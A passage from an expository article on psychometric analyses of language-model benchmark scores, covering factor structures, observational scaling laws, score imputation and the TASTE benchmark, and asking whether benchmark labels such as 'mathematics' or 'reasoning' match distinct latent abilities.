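An analyst who starts from the labels can test more specific hypotheses than an exploratory analysis allows. They can test whether mathematics benchmarks correlate more strongly with each other than with coding benchmarks, whether adding a mathematics factor improves the fit to the scores, and whether a factor built from randomly chosen questions would improve it just as much.

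### Correlations within and across categories

The simplest test uses only the correlations between benchmarks. Epoch AI sorted benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, then computed a rank correlation for each pair. A rank correlation compares the order in which two benchmarks place the models and ignores the size of the gaps. The median was 0.79 within a category, 0.68 across categories and 0.73 overall. The earlier four-benchmark example used the first two figures. These figures come from Epoch AI's headline statement, which counts 17 benchmarks. Its methods note counts 15 and swaps 0.79 and 0.68. The headline order is probably right, because the text beside it describes the correlations as nearly as high across categories as within them.

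The categories narrowly pass the test. "Other" is a leftover group rather than an ability, so there is no particular reason to expect its benchmarks to give similar results. If pairs of "other" benchmarks count as same-category pairs, they may make the three real categories look less distinct than they are.

The gap of 0.11 is also uncertain. Two benchmarks needed only five models in common to be compared, and with five models, two unrelated benchmarks have a 12% chance of reaching a rank correlation of 0.7 or more. A median over more than 100 pairs is less noisy than a single correlation, but the same few models recur in many of the pairs.

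Epoch AI also warns that release dates affect the figures. One of its benchmarks, METR Time Horizons, has results from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models released that far apart will rank the same way on almost anything. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024. If benchmarks in one category tend to cover similar periods, their agreement is partly due to the models' release dates.

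### Four abilities from human testing

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) decided which tests should measure which abilities before looking at how the scores correlated. They chose 12 tests, three for each of four abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence. They took their data from the Hugging Face leaderboard in March 2024, which listed 3,862 models, and removed near-copies by comparing scores, names and parameter counts, leaving 591.

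The table shows averages of their published correlations. The diagonal gives the average correlation among the three tests in one category.

| Category and its tests | Fluid reasoning | Quantitative knowledge | Reading and writing | Domain knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning (HellaSwag, GSM8K, elementary mathematics) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Quantitative knowledge (three sets of MMLU mathematics questions) | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
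| Reading and writing (WinoGrande, US history, European history) | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Domain knowledge (law and ethics, health, miscellaneous) | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

Domain knowledge is the only category whose tests correlate more strongly with one another than with the tests in any other category. Fluid reasoning is the weakest of the other three, because its tests correlate more strongly with those in every other category than with one another. Some of the mathematics tests are short and noisy, which lowers their correlations, but that can't explain the whole pattern. HellaSwag (10,042 questions) and GSM8K (1,319 questions) both have a reliability of 0.99, yet they correlate at only 0.58. HellaSwag correlates at 0.95 with WinoGrande, a "reading" test in which the model fills a gap in a sentence with one of two words.

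Given these correlations, the planned model, with four ability factors and a general factor above them, was unlikely to work. The estimated residual variances were negative for two of the ability factors. A variance cannot be negative, so the solution could not be interpreted. This often happens when a general factor already accounts for everything a narrower factor was supposed to explain.

Ilić and Gignac then tried a bifactor model with one general factor on all 12 tests and one narrower factor shared by the six knowledge and reading tests. They also let three pairs of tests correlate beyond what the factors implied: HellaSwag with WinoGrande, the two history tests, and two of the mathematics sets. The model had a CFI of 0.984 and an RMSEA of 0.089. Loadings averaged 0.81 on the general factor and 0.50 on the narrower factor, so the narrower factor explains roughly a quarter of the variance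 in its six tests.

The good fit is weaker evidence than it would have been for the original plan, because this structure was chosen after the first one failed on the same models. However, the merged factor has some independent support from how the two factors relate to model size. The general factor correlated with parameter count at 0.54, and the merged factor at only 0.11 (0.62 and 0.42 with rank correlations). General scores kept rising slowly up to 80 billion parameters, while the merged factor showed essentially no relation to size above 45 billion. If the two factors were the same quantity, they should have followed the same curve.

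Question format alone does not explain the merged factor. Five of its six tests consist of four-option MMLU questions, but so do four mathematics tests outside the factor. Difficulty could explain it, because easy tests tend to correlate best with each other. Models averaged 50% to 65% on the five MMLU tests in the factor and 31% to 43% on the four mathematics tests, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

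The three extra correlations also show that tests can share something that none of the structure's factors represents. Denis Federiakin found similar leftover correlations in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*. A strict one-factor structure does not allow such correlations.

Federiakin also suggests why benchmark names might not match factors. Developers of psychological tests now mostly define an attribute first and then write items whose answers the attribute should cause. Benchmark builders instead seem to collect a very large number of tasks on a topic and treat the score as representing the topic. A set of questions can be a fair sample of school mathematics even if the answers don't depend on a single ability. Someone who needs those particular tasks done can use the score, but has less reason to expect it to predict performance on other kinds of mathematics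 questions.

### Six structures for one leaderboard

The most thorough test of given categories is the work of Hardy and colleagues, who used more than 4,000 models and over 20,000 items from the newer version of the leaderboard. Its six benchmarks are:

- MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU
- IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check
- BBH, a collection of 23 difficult and varied tasks
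- MuSR, the long reasoning puzzles
- GPQA, the graduate-level science questions
- the hardest level of MATH

Fitting a factor model to 20,000 items at once is impractical, so the team drew 400 random samples with a small number of items from each benchmark. They fitted six structures to each sample and combined the results. The structures were independent benchmark factors, one general factor, a hierarchy, correlated benchmark factors, and a bifactor model with or without correlations among its benchmark factors. If the factors were independent, a model's mathematics score would give no information about its science score. In the hierarchy, the general factor affects an item only through the benchmark's factor, whereas in the bifactor model it affects the item directly.

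As a control, Hardy and colleagues repeated the analysis after randomly reassigning the sampled items to benchmarks. Each "benchmark" kept its number of items, but a group labelled GPQA might now contain a mathematics problem, a puzzle and a law question. If a structure fits just as well with these random groups, its good fit comes from its many adjustable parameters, not from the labels. The shuffled figures in the table are the fit with the true labels plus the estimated effect of reassignment. The general factor does not use the labels, so shuffling cannot change its fit.

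| Structure | CFI | CFI, shuffled | RMSEA | RMSEA, shuffled | Held-out prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.090 | 0.105 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchy | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.054 | 0.059 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.054 | 0.059 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.049 | 0.058 | 0.95 |
| Correlated bifactor | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.043 | 0.049 | 0.77 |

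Independent factors fit the data poorly, although readers assume something close to this structure whenever they treat six benchmark scores as six separate facts about a model. A single general factor fits far better, and adding benchmark factors improves the fit further. No structure reaches the usual CFI threshold of 0.90, but all except the independent-factor structure meet the usual standard for an excellent RMSEA. Hardy and colleagues point out that methodologists set those thresholds using much smaller samples.

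How much the labels contribute depends on the fit index. The bifactor model improves RMSEA by 0.010 over the general-factor model, and 0.009 of that improvement disappears when the items are shuffled across groups, so nearly all of it comes from the true labels. CFI improves by 0.083, of which 0.046 disappears with shuffling, so the labels account for a little over half. The shuffled groups probably improve RMSEA so little because it penalizes extra parameters more heavily than CFI does. On either index, the labels carry some information about which items belong together.

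The correlated bifactor model still has a CFI of 0.87 when the items are shuffled, higher than the plain bifactor model with correct labels. Only 13% of its CFI advantage over the general-factor model depends on the labels. Without the shuffling control, an analyst who picked the best-fitting structure would have taken its fit as strong evidence for six related abilities.

Predictive accuracy is a poor guide to whether factors are separate. The model with independent factors predicts held-out responses as well as any other, even though it has the worst fit. This is probably because the software predicts each item from the factor for its own benchmark, so a false assumption about how benchmarks relate has little effect on its predictions. The low score for the correlated-factor model is also hard to interpret. The hierarchical model is a restricted version of it and fits equally well, but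 predicts much better (0.94 against 0.73), so part of the gap may come from how the software estimates the factors.

Items from different benchmarks are also related in ways that the benchmark names don't capture. Hardy and colleagues checked which pairs of items remained associated after accounting for each structure. In general, all six structures underestimated how strongly items from different benchmarks go together. The clearest exception was MuSR with IFEval, where the structures overestimated the association. Models that do well on IFEval do worse on MuSR than expected from their general level.

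### What moves the benchmark factors

A separate ability should also respond differently from other abilities to outside influences. Hardy and colleagues estimated how each factor in the bifactor model varies with a language model's number of parameters, its type of tuning and the contributor who submitted it. The table gives two of these associations, in units of each factor's scale, and each factor's reliability on held-out data.

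| Factor | Reliability | Ten times as many parameters | Chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.85 | +1.05 | −0.22 |
| IFEval | 0.68 | −0.08 | +1.82 |
| MATH | 0.62 | +0.13 | +0.29 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.29 | +0.52 | +0.08 |
| GPQA | 0.29 | +0.07 | −0.66 |
| MuSR | 0.29 | +0.04 | −1.03 |
| BBH | 0.25 | −0.05 | −0.03 |

IFEval has the strongest evidence for a separate factor. Its factor is almost unrelated to model size but very strongly related to the chat template, a fixed wording that marks the turns of a conversation. MMLU-Pro's factor grows with model size beyond the growth in general ability, which is consistent with larger models storing more facts. BBH's factor is unreliable, and none of the tuning methods was clearly related to it. As far as these data show, models improve on BBH by improving in general ability.

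The low reliabilities are partly due to the small item samples. A factor measured with all 5,758 BBH items would be more reliable than one measured with a handful. But IFEval and MATH were measured with equally small samples, so sample size does not explain the contrast between them and the other four benchmarks.

These results provide little evidence about whether the label "reasoning" matches a latent ability. The paper describes BBH, MuSR and GPQA as reasoning benchmarks. Using the chat template is associated with a large drop on MuSR's factor, a smaller drop on GPQA's and no drop on BBH's, which is evidence against a common reasoning ability beyond the general factor. But none of the six structures included a factor shared by only those three benchmarks, so the team never tested one. They tested whether benchmark names match factors, which is a narrower question than whether task labels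 do.

A factor in leaderboard scores can reflect a popular training recipe as easily as an ability, because people who submit many models tend to reuse the same data and recipe. Hardy and colleagues divided the variation in leaderboard scores among several sources. The benchmark accounted for 43%, because some benchmarks are harder than others. The contributor accounted for 8.6%, the model's architecture for 4.2%, and its tuning and deployment type for 1.9%. They defined a contributor as a Hugging Face account combined with information on whether the model and its base model are still available. After they controlled for model size and tuning, contributors still accounted for about 3% of the variance in the estimated abilities.

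Model size was linked to about 40% of the total variation in scores, but raw scores rose with size at very uneven rates. The standard deviation of the slopes across benchmarks, contributors and the other sources was 94% of the average slope, and differences between benchmarks contributed most to this spread. The link between size and the general factor was much steadier. Higher scores on a benchmark from larger models are therefore poor evidence that the ability it is named after has improved, because general ability could account for most of the gain.

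Ranking models by the general factor instead of raw scores also changes which models rank highest. The factor ranking correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard's. About 90% of the models in the leaderboard's top 1% were in the top 10% by the general factor, but only one was in the top 1%.

### Evidence from single questions

The analyses so far used each question's benchmark as an input. If the benchmarks measure different things, the questions should also group by benchmark without that input. Huang and Gu (2026), in *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference*, tested this on metabench, a set of 858 diagnostic questions selected from six benchmarks on the older Hugging Face leaderboard. They had complete answers from 5,055 models and recorded each answer only as right or wrong.

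Their model resembles item response theory with three abilities. After rotation, the questions fell into blocks that largely followed their sources:

- GSM8K's questions loaded most strongly on the first factor, which Huang and Gu call quantitative reasoning.
- HellaSwag and WinoGrande dominated the second, which they call procedural commonsense.
- TruthfulQA loaded most strongly on the third, which they call misconception resistance.

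This is good evidence that questions from one benchmark have something in common, but it isn't evidence for exactly three abilities, because Huang and Gu chose that number after finding that it gave a stable and readable result. They also used varimax rotation, so general ability is spread across all three.

The second factor repeats a pattern from the earlier study, where Ilić and Gignac classified HellaSwag under fluid reasoning and WinoGrande under reading, and the two correlated at 0.95. Here they share a factor under a third name, "commonsense". Both benchmarks require the model to choose the words that best complete a short everyday text. The same questions can evidently be given at least three ability labels, and the scores provide no grounds for choosing among them.

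Huang and Gu also calculated how precisely the factors rank the models. On each factor, any of the five models with the highest estimates could plausibly have ranked first, and many of these models had plausible ranks spanning dozens or hundreds of positions. Even if a factor is real, 858 questions may be too few to determine which of the leading models is strongest on it.

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions with subject labels such as mathematics, chemistry and engineering. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, a small student project at Stanford University, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson tested whether its eight subjects form separate factors, using 29 models and 428 multiple-choice questions. With so few models, the correlations between questions could not support a confirmatory factor analysis, so the students used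 other methods.

Their main figure is a coefficient called hierarchical omega, which should give the share of variance in total scores that comes from a general factor. They obtained 0.998 and concluded that the benchmark measures one general reasoning ability. The figure doesn't support that conclusion. Their formula is

ω = (Σλ)² / [(Σλ)² + Σ(1 − λ²)]

where λ is each question's loading on the general factor. The bottom line contains the general factor and the noise in each question, but has no term for subject factors, so the formula cannot detect them. It also approaches 1 for any long test. With 428 questions that each load only 0.3, it gives 0.98. The students' results for single subjects show the same effect, with 0.936 for the 18 engineering questions and 0.994 for the 122 questions in biology and medicine.

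Adding the missing term would not help much. If each of eight equally large subjects had its own factor, with loadings half as strong as those on the general factor, hierarchical omega would still be about 0.97. This is because adding up hundreds of questions magnifies what they all share.

The students' other checks are more informative. Subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variance along the three main dimensions of the answers. After the students removed the general factor, questions from the same subject had almost the same average correlation (−0.462) as questions from different subjects (−0.466). For the four subjects with at least 50 questions, ability estimates from one subject correlated at 0.81 to 0.87 with estimates from the whole test. These correlations are high partly because the whole test includes the subject's own questions.

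Average accuracy was 17%, so many correct answers were probably lucky guesses, which would hide modest differences between subjects. Sharma and colleagues have therefore ruled out large subject differences in this set, but not smaller ones.

### Separating ability from format

In most of these results, a factor specific to one benchmark could reflect either the ability the benchmark is named for or the way it asks questions and scores answers. In the question-level analysis, for example, GSM8K tests mathematics, but it is also the only one of the six benchmarks where the model has to produce a number instead of choosing an option. The factor on which GSM8K dominates could therefore reflect mathematical ability or the answer format.

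The six-benchmark leaderboard has the same problem. In the bifactor model, only the benchmark factors for IFEval and MATH had a reliability above 0.3. Hardy and colleagues attribute this to the two benchmarks' clearly defined tasks, but these are also the only two where the language model writes its own answer. The other four are multiple-choice on this leaderboard. The use of a chat template is similarly ambiguous, because it reflects training to follow instructions and also changes how the questions are presented to the language model.

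Hardy and colleagues describe in general terms how such a format effect would enter the data. Suppose models differ in some trait z that the structure leaves out, such as how reliably they produce the required output format. If two items depend on z with strengths b₁ and b₂, their scores gain an extra covariance of

b₁ × b₂ × variance of z

The software has no factor for z, so when all the affected items come from one benchmark, it assigns this covariance to that benchmark's factor, which the analyst names after the benchmark.

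Format can't be the whole explanation, though. If the IFEval and MATH factors reflected only the need to write an answer, tuning should affect both in the same way. But using the chat template is associated with a rise of 1.82 on one factor and 0.29 on the other. The MMLU tests also suggest that content matters, since mathematics separated from knowledge and reading even though all of those questions have four options, but differences in difficulty could also explain that result. The multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam support the format explanation. They use a single format across eight subjects, and the subject factors almost disappear, although 29 models may be too few to detect them.

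A better design would cross abilities with formats, as in Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix. A researcher could test three abilities, such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge, in three formats each: multiple choice, a short written answer, and a judgment on whether a proposed answer is correct. All three formats work for all three abilities. A coding question, for example, can offer four possible outputs of a program, ask for the output directly, or show one output and ask whether it is correct.

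This gives nine tests and 36 correlations between them. Nine correlations are between tests of the same ability in different formats, nine between tests of different abilities in the same format, and 18 between tests that share neither. The next table shows what to expect if the gap between Epoch AI's two medians came entirely from ability, entirely from format, or equally from both.

| Pair of tests | All ability | All format | Half and half |
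|---|---|---|---|
| Same ability, same format | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Same ability, different format | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.735 |
| Different ability, same format | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.735 |
| Different ability, different format | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The three explanations predict different numbers only in the two middle rows, but existing collections of benchmarks mostly supply the first and last. To fill in the middle rows, the researcher should start with one pool of questions per ability and randomly assign each question to one format. If the same question appeared in all three formats, a model that knew the relevant fact would pass all three versions, and the shared fact would look like a shared ability. The nine tests should also be about equally difficult. Free answers are usually harder than multiple choice, so the free-answer tests would need easier questions. Otherwise, the researcher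 could confuse format with difficulty.

Humanity's Last Exam already allows a rough version of this test, because about 24% of its questions are multiple-choice and 76% ask for a short answer. The students left out the short-answer questions, which would have needed another language model to grade. With both sets, a researcher could check whether a model's multiple-choice chemistry score predicts its short-answer chemistry score better than it predicts its short-answer physics score. The question writers chose the formats, so the two sets may also differ in topic and difficulty. Even so, a subject factor that appeared in both formats would be better evidence for a distinct ability than one that appeared in only one.

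## Predicting unseen benchmarks from a few dimensions

If a few latent abilities explain benchmark scores, we should be able to use estimates of a model's abilities to predict its score on a benchmark it hasn't been tested on. A structure with many adjustable parameters can fit existing scores by chance, but it is much less likely to predict new ones by chance. We can also test labels directly by checking whether a model's other coding scores help predict a new coding score more than its non-coding scores do.

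### Observational scaling laws

Developers already forecast performance from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Within one model family, such as the three sizes of Llama 2, the relationship is roughly

log(E) ≈ β log(C) + α

where E is the model's error and C its training compute. For scores that run from 0 to 1, an S-shaped logistic curve fits better than a straight line. Most families contain only three to five models, however, and each family needs its own β and α because some developers get more out of the same compute.

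In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) pool data from different model families. They assume that all models share a few capabilities and that families differ only in how efficiently they convert compute into those capabilities. The method has four steps.

1. Build a table of scores. The main table has 77 models from 21 families and eight benchmarks: MMLU, ARC Challenge, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, GSM8K, TruthfulQA, HumanEval and XWinograd, a multilingual test of working out what a pronoun refers to.
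2. Run a principal component analysis. Each model m then has three numbers, S₁, S₂ and S₃, each a weighted sum of its scores.
3. Relate these numbers to compute within each family f, using S ≈ θ log(C) + ν with a separate θ and ν for each family and component. For the first component, the straight line explains more than 90% of the variance within each family. The fit is looser for the other two.
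4. Fit a logistic curve for the target task, where Y is the model's accuracy:

log(Y / (1 − Y)) ≈ β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

The forecast needs only the fourth equation, so the method also works for models such as GPT-4, whose training compute is secret. The third step gives Ruan and colleagues a readable scale, on which any model's strength is the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match it.

Their fitted curve for unscrambling words, for example, is log(Y / (1 − Y)) = 2.00 log₁₀(C) − 6.11, with C in units of 10²¹ operations. Llama 2 7B used 84 units, which gives an expected accuracy of 9%. Ten times as much compute gives 44%, and a hundred times as much gives 85%. On a chart with only a few models, the ability could easily seem to appear suddenly, even though the curve is smooth.

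### How well the forecasts did

Earlier researchers had called several such tasks "emergent" and argued that small models' results could not predict performance on them. Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then forecast the scores of the 30 trained with more. For arithmetic tasks, they made the test harder by cutting the compute limit to a quarter and removing GSM8K from the predictors. On word unscrambling, questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication, their forecasts had a much lower mean squared error than forecasts based on compute or parameter count.

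The team also published its equations in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The forecasts for the four tasks held up. This is the best evidence in the paper, since nobody could have adjusted the equations to fit models that did not exist yet. However, the curve for transliterating words into phonetic symbols did not match the observed trend, and the forecast for GSM8K without step-by-step reasoning was somewhat off.

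The forecasts for agent tasks, in which a model takes many actions in sequence, are much weaker evidence. Ruan and colleagues held out the top 10% of models on two agent suites, which left only GPT-4 and Claude 2 to test on AgentBench and only GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The forecasts were accurate, but these models were strong on nearly everything, so a forecast from general capability alone might have been accurate too. When the team fitted AgentBench on 80% of the models and tested on the rest, the forecasts were somewhat too low.

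### What the three components are

The first component captures nearly 80% of the variance, and the three together capture about 97%. Ruan and colleagues describe them as general capability, reasoning (with high weights on mathematics and coding) and programming.

The 97% mostly reflects the benchmarks with widely spread scores, because the team did not rescale the benchmarks to equal variance. In the published table, HellaSwag scores range from 27% to 89%, while TruthfulQA scores range only from 32% to 60%. TruthfulQA accounts for roughly 2% of the total variance, so the three components could explain none of the variation in its scores and still reach 97%.

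The name "programming" is also uncertain, because HumanEval is the only coding benchmark in the table. A component that mainly follows HumanEval could reflect coding ability or something specific to HumanEval, and telling which would require a second coding benchmark.

The fitted equations provide another way to check the names, since Ruan and colleagues convert each one into weights on the original benchmarks.

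| Target | Largest weights | Other weights of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit subtraction | XWinograd 34.27, HumanEval 20.39 | MMLU 2.17, WinoGrande −7.96 |
| AgentBench | HumanEval 2.63, MMLU 2.34 | GSM8K −0.42 |
| AgentBoard | HumanEval 3.36, GSM8K 2.28 | MMLU −0.10 |
| GSM8K, answering directly | HumanEval 1.92, MMLU 1.53 | HellaSwag 1.22 |
| GSM8K, reasoning step by step | MMLU 5.03, HumanEval 2.58 | HellaSwag −0.10 |

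The forecast for subtraction was accurate, even though it depended most on a test of pronouns. The two agent suites have the same label but share only one of their two best predictors. The predictors for GSM8K change when the model is prompted to reason step by step, even though the questions are the same. The weights on these predictors are unstable when the predictors are highly correlated, so they are poor evidence about which abilities a task requires. Ruan and colleagues nevertheless use them to conclude that programming matters for agent performance, which may well be true but can't be established from these weights.

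### Filling in a mostly empty table

Recent models rarely have complete results on any fixed set of benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and had 2,604 scores for 11,172 cells, leaving 76.7% of the table empty. Their method, BenchPress, converts percentages to log-odds, rescales each benchmark, and then predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as

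overall average + offset for m + offset for b + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

where u₁ and u₂ belong to the model and v₁ and v₂ to the benchmark. The software chooses these values to match the known scores, with a penalty on large values. The model offset measures general strength, and the two products adjust for the fact that some models do unusually well on some benchmarks.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe the table as having two dimensions because a simpler method without offsets had its lowest error with two. BenchPress adds an offset to the two factors, so it has three numbers per model. Their other evidence comes from blocks of the table with no missing scores, where two components always explained more than 90% of the variance. Some of these blocks are tiny, and the one with the most benchmarks (13) contains only six models.

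To measure accuracy, they hid some of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest. The table shows the median error in percentage points.

| Method | Median error |
|---|---|
| Observational scaling laws, after filling the whole table | 12.2 |
| The benchmark's average score | 11.0 |
| One overall-strength number per model | 8.2 |
| Observational scaling laws, using the eight best-covered benchmarks | 5.9 |
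| GPT-5.5, shown similar models' scores without names | 4.7 |
| BenchPress | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.5, shown the same scores with names | 3.5 |

BenchPress beats observational scaling laws here partly because it can use every score a model has. Ruan and colleagues designed observational scaling laws for nearly complete tables of scores, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos say they are better suited to forecasting a stronger model's performance from weaker models alone.

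Although the median error is 4.6 points, individual predictions can be off by much more. The intervals that contain the true score 90% of the time are about 27 points wide, which is wider than the gap between a mediocre model and a leading one. The hidden scores also all came from benchmarks that someone had chosen to run and report. Errors on the scores that are actually missing could be larger, particularly if developers tend to leave out benchmarks on which their models do unexpectedly badly.

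The reported errors for new models are also too low, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos counted the known scores as predictions with zero error. For each of 27 models, they predicted scores using only older models and a few of the new model's own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Grok 3 Beta has 21 scores in the table, so with ten known, almost half of its errors were automatically zero.

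### Do labels help the forecasts?

In the experiment most relevant to task labels, Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed every other benchmark in the target's category. For instance, BenchPress had to predict a coding benchmark without using any other coding benchmark. Across 43 benchmarks, this did not detectably change the prediction error (p = 0.83 for relative error and 0.73 for absolute error). Removing benchmarks that correlated at 0.85 or more with the target, whatever their category, did increase the error (p < 0.001).

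This is evidence against the labels, because a distinct coding ability should make other coding scores hard to replace. It isn't conclusive, since the test could have missed a small effect and some categories are too broad to represent one ability. "Agentic and tool use", for example, covers 26 benchmarks, from customer service to cybersecurity. The labels could also matter in only some categories, and pooling the test over 43 benchmarks would tend to hide that.

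GPT-5.5's predictions provide some evidence on the other side. Giving GPT-5.5 the names of the models and benchmarks reduced its median error from 4.7 to 3.5 points, so the names contain information that the visible scores do not. That information might be what each benchmark tests, but it might also be a model's reputation or a leaderboard in its training data. An experiment that revealed only the benchmark's category would separate these explanations.

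The benchmarks that are hardest to predict are hard to interpret. In a separate analysis, Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted each benchmark from the single benchmark most correlated with it. The median of these correlations was 0.97. The weakest was 0.62, for a collection of safety tests best predicted by HumanEval. The next weakest were for MRCR v1, a test of finding information in long texts (0.68), and HealthBench, which covers medical conversations (−0.79).

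Low correlations could mean that these benchmarks measure something unusual, but the analysis accepted pairs with as few as five models in common. With so few models and more than a hundred candidates, the best correlation can easily be high by chance. Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out one such pair, which correlates at 0.99 on five models although one benchmark covers professional work and the other web search. HealthBench's negative correlation also looks like chance, since a real one would mean that models get worse at medical conversations as they get better at a long-context task.

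### Why good forecasts do not validate the names

Rotating the components doesn't change the forecasts, just as it doesn't change the correlations in a factor model. Below are three versions of the equation that Ruan and colleagues fitted for AgentBoard, all of which give every model exactly the same forecast.

| Choice of axes | log(Y / (1 − Y)) |
|---|---|
| The original components | 3.02 S₁ + 2.60 S₂ + 1.17 S₃ − 2.98 |
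| A = (S₁ + S₂)/√2 and B = (S₁ − S₂)/√2 | 3.97 A + 0.30 B + 1.17 S₃ − 2.98 |
| T = (3.02 S₁ + 2.60 S₂ + 1.17 S₃)/4.15, with two axes at right angles to it | 4.15 T − 2.98 |

Agent performance seems to depend about equally on general capability and reasoning with the original components, but only on one "agent ability" with T. Both sets of components give identical forecasts, so the forecasts are no reason to prefer either description.

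If R is any rotation, replacing S with RS and β with Rβ leaves the sum β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ unchanged. The same applies to the sum u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ in BenchPress, and its penalty on large values doesn't single out an axis. PCA picks its axes by variance alone, which doesn't give us reason to think they are abilities. Ruan and colleagues also tried a factorization that allows only positive weights and got a different set of components, including one they interpreted as reasoning and another as language understanding.

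Rotation doesn't change the number of dimensions. Three components gave the best forecasts on most of Ruan and colleagues' tasks, and BenchPress forecasts much better than a single number per model does. So scores have more than one predictable dimension, though the forecasts don't determine what to call them.

The two studies' second components show how unsettled the names are. In Ruan and colleagues' data, mathematics and coding are on the same side of the second component. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's second component, which they call "domain lean", has coding and long-context benchmarks at one end and competition mathematics and web search at the other. But the mathematics end includes two contests held in 2026, and the coding end includes several older benchmarks, so the component may partly reflect when a benchmark was in use.

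Good forecasts also don't rule out Epoch AI's "contingent" world, in which abilities are separate but developers improve them together. Forecasts there would stay accurate until somebody trained a model for only one of those abilities.

Ruan and colleagues' table contains such a model, Code Llama 7B, which is Llama 2 7B with further training, mostly on code. After that training, its HumanEval score rose from 13% to 34%, while HellaSwag fell from 78% to 61% and MMLU from 44% to 31%. These scores rise together across general-purpose models, so an analyst who had seen only those models would have expected HumanEval to fall too. The three-component model can represent this change because the table includes several families trained specially on code. A forecasting record is therefore informative only about models trained in roughly the same ways as existing ones.

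### TASTE, a possible exception

General capability may be a poor predictor of research judgment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 proposal pairs for which one researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart. Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time.

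The best model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, agreed on 60% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general agent benchmarks. A forecast based on general capability would have placed them well above weaker models.

The sample is too small to say much about how the models rank. The standard error of Fable 5's score is √(0.60 × 0.40 / 92), or about 5 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. If all 19 had guessed independently, the best would have reached 60% about 40% of the time. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the 92 pairs reuse only 50 proposals and a single proposal can appear in ten pairs.

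Fable 5's score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the maximum, which is some evidence that it was doing more than guessing. The gap between Fable 5 and the human estimate is 17 points, with a standard error of about 7, and is better supported than the gaps between models.

Even with a larger sample, scores near chance would be weak evidence for a separate ability. The word-unscrambling curve is almost flat for weak models and then climbs steeply, and current TASTE scores may be on the flat part of a similar curve. If so, general capability could predict TASTE scores well once models score above chance.

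The test's setup also seems to explain part of the low scores. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies a score of about 23% on the 18 pairs that answered the same question. A score that far below chance suggests that the model could tell the proposals apart but used the wrong criterion. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions in the researchers' rubric not to focus on this. When they removed the question, accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by an average of 17 points across models.

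A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE* also objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The commenter estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes per proposal, and the models wrote little and had no web search.

TASTE therefore gives a reason to test whether research judgment follows general capability, but doesn't yet show that the two diverge. Reliably detecting a 10-point difference between two models would take about 400 independent pairs, more than four times as many as the benchmark has. A proper test would also predict TASTE scores from the models' other scores, which Baig and colleagues did not do, and check whether the prediction errors are larger than sampling error allows.

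## Model size, model family and release date as explanations

Mixing models of different sizes can inflate correlations, just as pooling generations can. When two unrelated skills both improve with training compute, models trained with more compute will tend to be better at both, so a general factor can appear even if models have no general ability.

Suppose that mathematics and coding scores each rise by 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute, and that each score also varies with a standard deviation of 5 points for reasons unrelated to compute or to the other score. If the sampled models are spread evenly over a range of compute on a logarithmic scale, the width of that range determines the correlation between the two scores.

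| Highest compute in the sample, relative to the lowest | Correlation between mathematics and coding |
|---|---|
| The same | 0 |
| 10 times | 0.25 |
| 100 times | 0.57 |
| 1,000 times | 0.75 |

Variation in model size may be one reason why general factors are stronger in language models than in people. Ilić and Gignac found that a general factor explained 66% of the variance in their models' scores, compared with 40% to 50% in typical human samples. They suggest that the figure was higher because their benchmarks were more alike than the tests in a human battery. But their models also ranged widely in size, which has no counterpart in human testing.

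Controlling for model size does not fully settle why benchmark scores correlate, because size might raise a real general ability, and the adjustment would then remove the effect of that ability too. A correlation that remains after the adjustment is evidence that the scores share something besides size. If the correlation disappears, it could have come from a general ability or from two separate skills that both improve with size.

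### Removing parameter count

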